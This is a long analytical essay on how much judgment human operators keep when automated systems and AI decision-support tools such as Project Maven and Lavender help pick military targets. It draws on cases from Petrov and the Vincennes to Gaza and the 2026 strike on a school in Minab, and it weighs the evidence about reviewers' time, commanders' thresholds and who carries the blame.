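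Neither of Petrov's first two reasons was on the display. He knew what a genuine attack should look like and how the machine might fail, the kind of knowledge Hawley wanted Patriot crews to have. He also thought it had helped that he was an engineer with a civilian education. He believed that colleagues who had learned only to give and obey orders might have reported an attack.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait could not have reasoned exactly as he did. A single anti-radiation missile is a plausible attack, so they had no reason to doubt the number on the screen. They might have asked which Iraqi aircraft could have launched it, given that Iraq's air force was not flying. But to do that in a minute, they would have needed the knowledge and practice in using it.

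Petrov's discretion was narrower than popular accounts suggest. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have recognised the error themselves. Most of what is known about his thinking comes from what he recalled years later. The case shows that a trained officer can reject a warning that a computer rates as highly reliable, but it is poor evidence of how often officers do so.

### Two ways to divide the work

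Petrov's scepticism was personal, but an armed force can try to build scepticism, or trust, into its procedures. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared how the US Army and Navy had done this. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify tracks automatically and can fire unless a person intervenes.

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
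|---|---|---|
| Usual authority | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors took part in identifying a track, even when automatic functions were available |
| Emphasis in training | Speed, drills and trust in the system | The possibility of equipment failure and the crew's responsibility |
| Best-known failure | Crews accepted false labels in 2003 | A crew spread false reports in 1988 while its system held accurate data |

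Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. They conclude that neither approach can prevent every accident, and that armed forces should choose procedures to suit the technology and the mission.

The contrast is useful, but the evidence for the Navy's side is thinner. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It also makes human control look less cautious, because it instructs sailors that if time is short and a contact does not give the correct identification reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who follows that rule shoots despite distrusting the equipment.

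Two famous failures cannot establish which approach is safer. The *Vincennes* crew was in a gun battle, unlike the Patriot crews, and nobody has published how many tracks each service identified correctly. Researchers would need those figures for crews under similar pressure to compare the two approaches.

A more recent case suggests that the Navy has not solved the problem. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as an anti-ship missile. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's staff got their first sign of trouble when their lawyer noticed that a supposed enemy missile had a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Another missile narrowly missed a second jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super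 Hornet* attributes the two incidents to several factors, during a week when attacks from Yemen had strained the crews and their equipment.

The Army has moved towards the Navy's arrangement. Its proposed Fire Coordination Center resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, with more people and sources of information than a Patriot van. This arrangement should help a crew catch a false label, but it also gives them more voice circuits on which a false report can spread, as one did on the *Vincennes*.

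### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when people and machines share control, too much of the blame for an accident usually falls on the nearest operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts dwelt on human error.

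The tactical director in the Hornet case fits this description best. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after the missile had left the launcher. Hawley thought this was unjust because the crews had done what their training and commanders had encouraged. The pilot's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

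The other cases fit less well. Investigators found no negligence in the Tornado crew. After the *Vincennes* disaster, Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had advised Rogers on air threats, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his period in command. The Department of Defense did attribute the errors to people and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, so the technology kept its reputation, but the operators were not punished for the errors. Crowe nevertheless recommended improving the displays, such as by showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and so implicitly admitted that a system can work as designed and still be hard to use.

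Elish's idea can also lead people to excuse too much. The adviser on the *Vincennes* had the right altitude in front of him and some time to look at it. The tactical director may have had only seconds to undo an order that had an unexpected effect. A fair inquiry would ask what each of them was allowed to do, what they could have known and how much time they had, before it considered whether they deserved a reprimand.

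### What the inquiries could not establish

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the right clue easier to find. To anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner, its civilian code stands out from everything else the crew heard, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes at the time too. Hindsight may also have misled the Army board when it decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the missile.

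An armed force that investigates itself also has a reputation to protect. When Crowe endorsed the *Vincennes* report, he blamed the disaster mainly on Iran's actions. He later acknowledged on American television that the ship had been inside Iranian waters, although its warnings to the airliner had said it was in international waters. The published version of the report omits most of the rules of engagement and many entries in the timeline. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the Hornet. Some inquiries nevertheless published findings that reflected badly on their own side. Fogarty published the data that contradicted his own service's sailors, and the British board criticised British planning and instructions as well as the American battery.

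The *Vincennes* tapes recorded the radar data and the buttons that many operators pressed, but not what Rogers and the two officers beside him had called up on their consoles. Fogarty could therefore establish that the correct altitude was in the system, but not whether any of the three had seen it.

Like soldiers' refusals, the mistakes that crews avoided mostly went unrecorded. Hawley heard of several close calls with Patriots in the 1991 war, but only as anecdotes. The sailors on the *Sides* who recognised a civilian flight are in the official record only because another ship shot it down.

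## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Rear Admiral Fogarty could check the *Vincennes* crew's memories against the ship's tapes. By contrast, most of what the public knows about the targeting software that armed forces have adopted since 2017 comes from journalists, anonymous officers and groups that count the dead. These sources can often establish whom a strike killed, but seldom what a reviewer saw on screen beforehand.

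### From sensor to approval

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts. One is computer vision, in which algorithms trained on drone footage pick out vehicles, people and other objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the American company Palantir, which combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with written reports in one display. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan and published by The Washington Institute, says that by the time of the 2026 war with Iran, the system also used Anthropic's language model Claude as an extra layer of reasoning.

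The Pentagon keeps the details secret, and they probably differ between commands. In simplified form, a target passes through these stages:

| Stage | What the software can do | What a person can add or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mark objects in video and images | Point out something it missed, or send a drone for another look |
| Fusion | Match the object with database records and reports | Correct an old record or supply a newer one |
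| Nomination | Recommend and rank targets | Drop a target or ask for more intelligence |
| Review | Assemble the file on each target | Analysts, lawyers and civilian-harm specialists can object |
| Approval | Suggest a weapon and pass the file to a commander | The commander can approve, delay or refuse |
| Attack | Send coordinates to a ship, aircraft or battery | The crew can query the order, and can sometimes call off the weapon |

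When officials say that a human decides, they usually mean the approval stage. Whether a commander refuses at that stage depends on what other people did earlier. If the file describes a building as a naval headquarters and nobody has objected, she is allowed to refuse but has no reason to. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

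The same technology can also give other people more choices. According to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile launcher 20 minutes sooner may still have time to fly around it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

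Maven reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after, and published the results with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reproduces the main figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

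| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. By that estimate, 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. Maven could still have contributed to the 35, since the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets and speed up attacks. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. If the numbers were about 9 of 64 and 32 of 153, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

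The larger problem is that the rules changed in the same year. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without new software.

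The first rule change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes nine months under looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would be a fairer test of Maven, although it would leave few strikes to count. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Airwars analysis itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases.

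The same lack of data weakens the case for Maven. Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm in Somalia. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account mentions no figures. Manson reports that the first generation of Maven's models was less than 30 per cent accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained the algorithms on footage from there.

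An attack in Syria shows more clearly how a detection can lead to a strike. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, most surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

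In this case, software gave the commander a decision he would not otherwise have had. If the vehicle had carried fighters coming to Baghdadi's aid, detecting it might have saved American lives. But detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside, and the commander had to judge that during a raid. He could have ordered someone to watch the vehicle for longer, at some risk to his own troops.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

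The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that ranked people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

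According to these officers, a check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and about two weeks into the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

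That check could catch only one kind of mistake. A police officer or an aid worker who communicated in similar ways to a militant would pass it, and so would a man who had been given a militant's old telephone. If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people it attacked by mistake.

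Other software, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man entered his home. Attacking him there was easier than finding him elsewhere, but it endangered his family and neighbours. Hours could pass between the alert and the attack, and some officers recalled bombing a house after the man had left. A careful reviewer would therefore have needed to check the man's location as well as his identity.

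The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told The Guardian, which published the officers' accounts at the same time, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied that the database was a list of people officers could attack.

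A lecture given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, before the war, provides some evidence against the military's description. The head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how his team had used machine learning to find new members of armed groups. The method was to start from known members, look for people with similar features, rank the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of how such software works, but it is not evidence of how long anyone spent on a target in the war.

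The two sides may also be describing different things, since the written rules could require an independent check while commanders in a hurry accepted 20 seconds as sufficient. The officers' testimony is better evidence of practice than a policy statement, but it comes from six anonymous people, who may have had reason to stress how little choice they had. Nobody has published a count of the targets reviewers rejected.

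### Where commanders set the bar

Blaming the outcome on credulous reviewers leaves out the people who decided how much certainty to require. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Minimum score | People marked | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked |
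|---|---|---|---|
| 90 out of 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 70 out of 100 | 300 | 240 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold triples the number of names on the list but multiplies the mistakes by twelve. The software has not changed, and a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name might not notice any difference. Discretion has moved to whoever set the threshold, as Bovens and Zouridis would expect, although here that person may be a commander instead of an engineer.

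Commanders also decided how many bystanders an attack could kill. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. According to the newspaper, officers often estimated how many people were in a building with a simple model based on mobile phone use in the surrounding area. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack and said it had acted within the law.

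The software did not require any of these limits. Commanders could have run Lavender with a higher threshold and a limit of one civilian, or attacked the same houses from a list compiled by hand. But software makes a permissive limit easier to use because it finds people to attack faster. Even a commander who accepts weak evidence can attack only people who have been found, and several of the officers said that finding them was slow work before the war.

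More recent evidence mostly concerns the results of attacks. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters by name as dead or probably dead by May that year, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. If the list was complete, about 17 per cent of the dead were fighters. The true share could be higher, because the database would omit any fighters Israel had killed but not identified. The military disputed the figures, which cover the whole war, including attacks that did not involve Lavender.

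### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The attack killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a UN fact-finding mission. Other counts range from 150 to 175. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

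Bloomberg published the fullest account of how this happened in September 2026, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said: military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then included it among the targets it recommended for the first day. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

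The UN mission announced on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the attack on the school and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. For the school, the mission named the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

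According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission also rejected the possibility that the Americans had hit the school by accident while attacking the base. Anzalone describes this as intentionally targeting a school building, which can easily mislead because someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission thought American forces had acted recklessly, which fits Bloomberg's account of a deliberate attack on a site that nobody had checked properly.

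The United States has been less forthcoming. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. As of late September, the military had not officially accepted responsibility.

### Old data, missing staff and trust in the software

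Bloomberg's sources blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026), a partisan newsletter writer, summarised the investigation in detail under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes further than the evidence, since the Pentagon has published no findings and its officials listed AI as one of several causes.

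The first problem was outdated intelligence. The school building had once stood inside the naval compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). By 2018 commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

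One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The analyst had done what the fusion stage requires, but for almost seven years the correction did not reach anyone who could use it. Like the planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, those who checked the main database would have found the old description confirmed.

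The staffing cuts removed people who might have checked other sources. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site.

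The old team might have missed the mistake too. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each and might have chosen to examine others. But a building next to a military base, with its own entrance and a football pitch, is the kind of site such a team is meant to find. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians American forces harmed over the previous year. They were speaking about the whole year's operations, and some may have been defending their own work.

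AI's role is the hardest to isolate. Maven cut the time needed to compile and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

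If both accounts are right, the staff relied on a check that the supplier did not think it had sold them. That is a failure of training and procurement as much as of psychology. Whether it was automation bias depends on what other information the reviewers had. They could not access the 2019 note, but they could access recent satellite images. A reviewer who saw the pitch in those images and still approved the target would fit the definition, but one who never had time to open them would not.

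Without Maven, planners working from the same database might still have put the site on a target list, because the label was wrong before Maven processed it. But they would probably have produced a shorter list and might have spent longer on each entry. Maven could therefore have contributed to the deaths even if it processed its data as designed.

CNN's sources placed more responsibility on commanders. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, they said that senior officers had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the attack on the school. Officers who knowingly used old data were risking other people's lives, which is different from unknowingly relying on a computer's error. Both accounts could be true if the commanders saw general warnings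 about the databases while their staff assumed that Maven would catch individual errors. No published evidence establishes whether the Minab entry carried a warning.

### Eighty-six seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. If one person had reviewed the first day's targets as they came up, without a break, the time for each would have been

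*86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds*

Sixty people working eight-hour shifts could have kept 20 reviewers on duty at all times and given each target about 29 minutes of one person's attention. In that time a reviewer can compare a summary with a recent image and telephone someone who knows the area, whereas 86 seconds is only enough to read the summary.

These figures are limits rather than estimates, because nobody has disclosed how many people reviewed the targets. They also leave out earlier planning. Buildings do not move, so staff can examine most of them before a war starts. Twenty people working eight hours a day for ten days have 1,600 hours, or 96 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Bloomberg's sources said the order for such an extensive attack came only in the last days of February, which left much less time than in past conflicts. But the entry for the school had been wrong for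 years, and staff could have corrected it before the order came.

A commander who has to approve every target personally would still have 86 seconds for each one, however many analysts worked below her. She can approve targets in batches, delegate some approvals or trust the people who prepared the files. In any of these cases, somebody sorting the list days earlier may have made the effective decision.

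Armed forces can also use the time that software saves to reduce staff. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the targeting work of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour. If 20 people divided these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

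The pace in Iran slowed after the first day. At an average of 433 targets a day over 30 days, a single reviewer would have 3 minutes 20 seconds for each target, and 20 reviewers dividing the targets among themselves would have a little over an hour for each. The Washington Institute spreads the same 13,000 targets over 38 days, which allows slightly more time per target.

In Gaza, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At 29 minutes per name, 100 officers would each need a little over 22 shifts. That is a large commitment, but an army that had just called up hundreds of thousands of reservists could have met it. Here too, if reviewers had only 20 seconds, it was because their superiors had decided to attack sooner or to assign the staff elsewhere.

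Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, thinks there is too little time for review to avoid mistakes. He is probably right about the pace in Iran, but a slower pace does not guarantee a better review. The drone crew in Uruzgan had more than three hours to assess three vehicles and still misidentified the people in them.

### The final decision

The public does not know who approved the attack on the school, what the file contained or how long that person spent on it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that decision could have been a commander's judgment on this particular building or a signature on a list of several hundred targets.

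The Pentagon may already have the answers, because an officer from outside Central Command investigated the attack and interviewed service members involved in it. Central Command received the findings in April, according to CNN, but a defence official said more work was necessary because the mistakes went back years. In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

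The inquiry will be most useful if it establishes how many other targets people rejected that day. If reviewers removed 100 of 1,100 recommendations but missed the school, they were exercising judgment and made a terrible mistake, whereas if they removed none, the approval stage may have been a formality. The people who launched the missiles probably could not have corrected either failure because, like an artillery crew with a grid reference, they may have had coordinates but no image showing the playground.

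### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises later reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before an attack.

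These changes address the failure Bloomberg described. A street map or a school's website could expose an error in the military database. A flag also gives a reviewer grounds to refuse a target. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, hoped software would give soldiers such grounds.

However, Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless someone amends the entry, the same error may return in the next plan. Reviewers could also learn to dismiss the flags if most are false alarms or if commanders care mainly about the number of targets. Officers reportedly disregarded warnings before the attack on Minab, and better warnings will not help if officers disregard those too.

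Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, argues that the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. After an attack as serious as this one, analysts normally review all the available intelligence to work out what happened. CNN's sources said commanders had not ordered that review by early July, and one said it could not take place alongside the independent investigation. This may justify the delay, but Central Command went on attacking targets for months without the lessons such a review might have provided.

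### Drones that complete the attack

In Ukraine, the operator of a small attack drone normally steers it into the target by watching video from its camera. Russian jamming often cuts the link in the final few hundred metres, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Some Ukrainian drones therefore carry a small computer that can finish the flight. The operator selects a vehicle on the screen, the computer locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself from there.

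Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit would need about 13 drones to destroy ten vehicles, instead of 50 to 100. The operator still chooses the target, so under the Pentagon's definitions these drones would usually count as semi-autonomous.

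The operator may lose the chance to change his mind once a drone has locked on. A drone that locks on to a vehicle from 500 metres away and flies at 25 metres per second arrives 20 seconds later. In that time, soldiers might climb out with their hands up, or the operator might notice a red cross on the vehicle's side. He can still turn the drone away if the video link survives and the software accepts a command to abort, but if jamming has cut the link, he can neither see the change nor act on it.

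Without the computer, a jammed drone would probably have missed, so the enemy's jamming sometimes saved people after the operator had lost the ability to call off the strike. The new drone's image tracker may also switch from a tank to a car passing in front of it. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell can take more than 20 seconds to land, so the drone's operator may be using more recent information than the gunners when he commits to a strike.

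Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Jammers cannot block the signal in the fibre, so the operator normally keeps the video feed and the controls through the last 20 seconds before impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.
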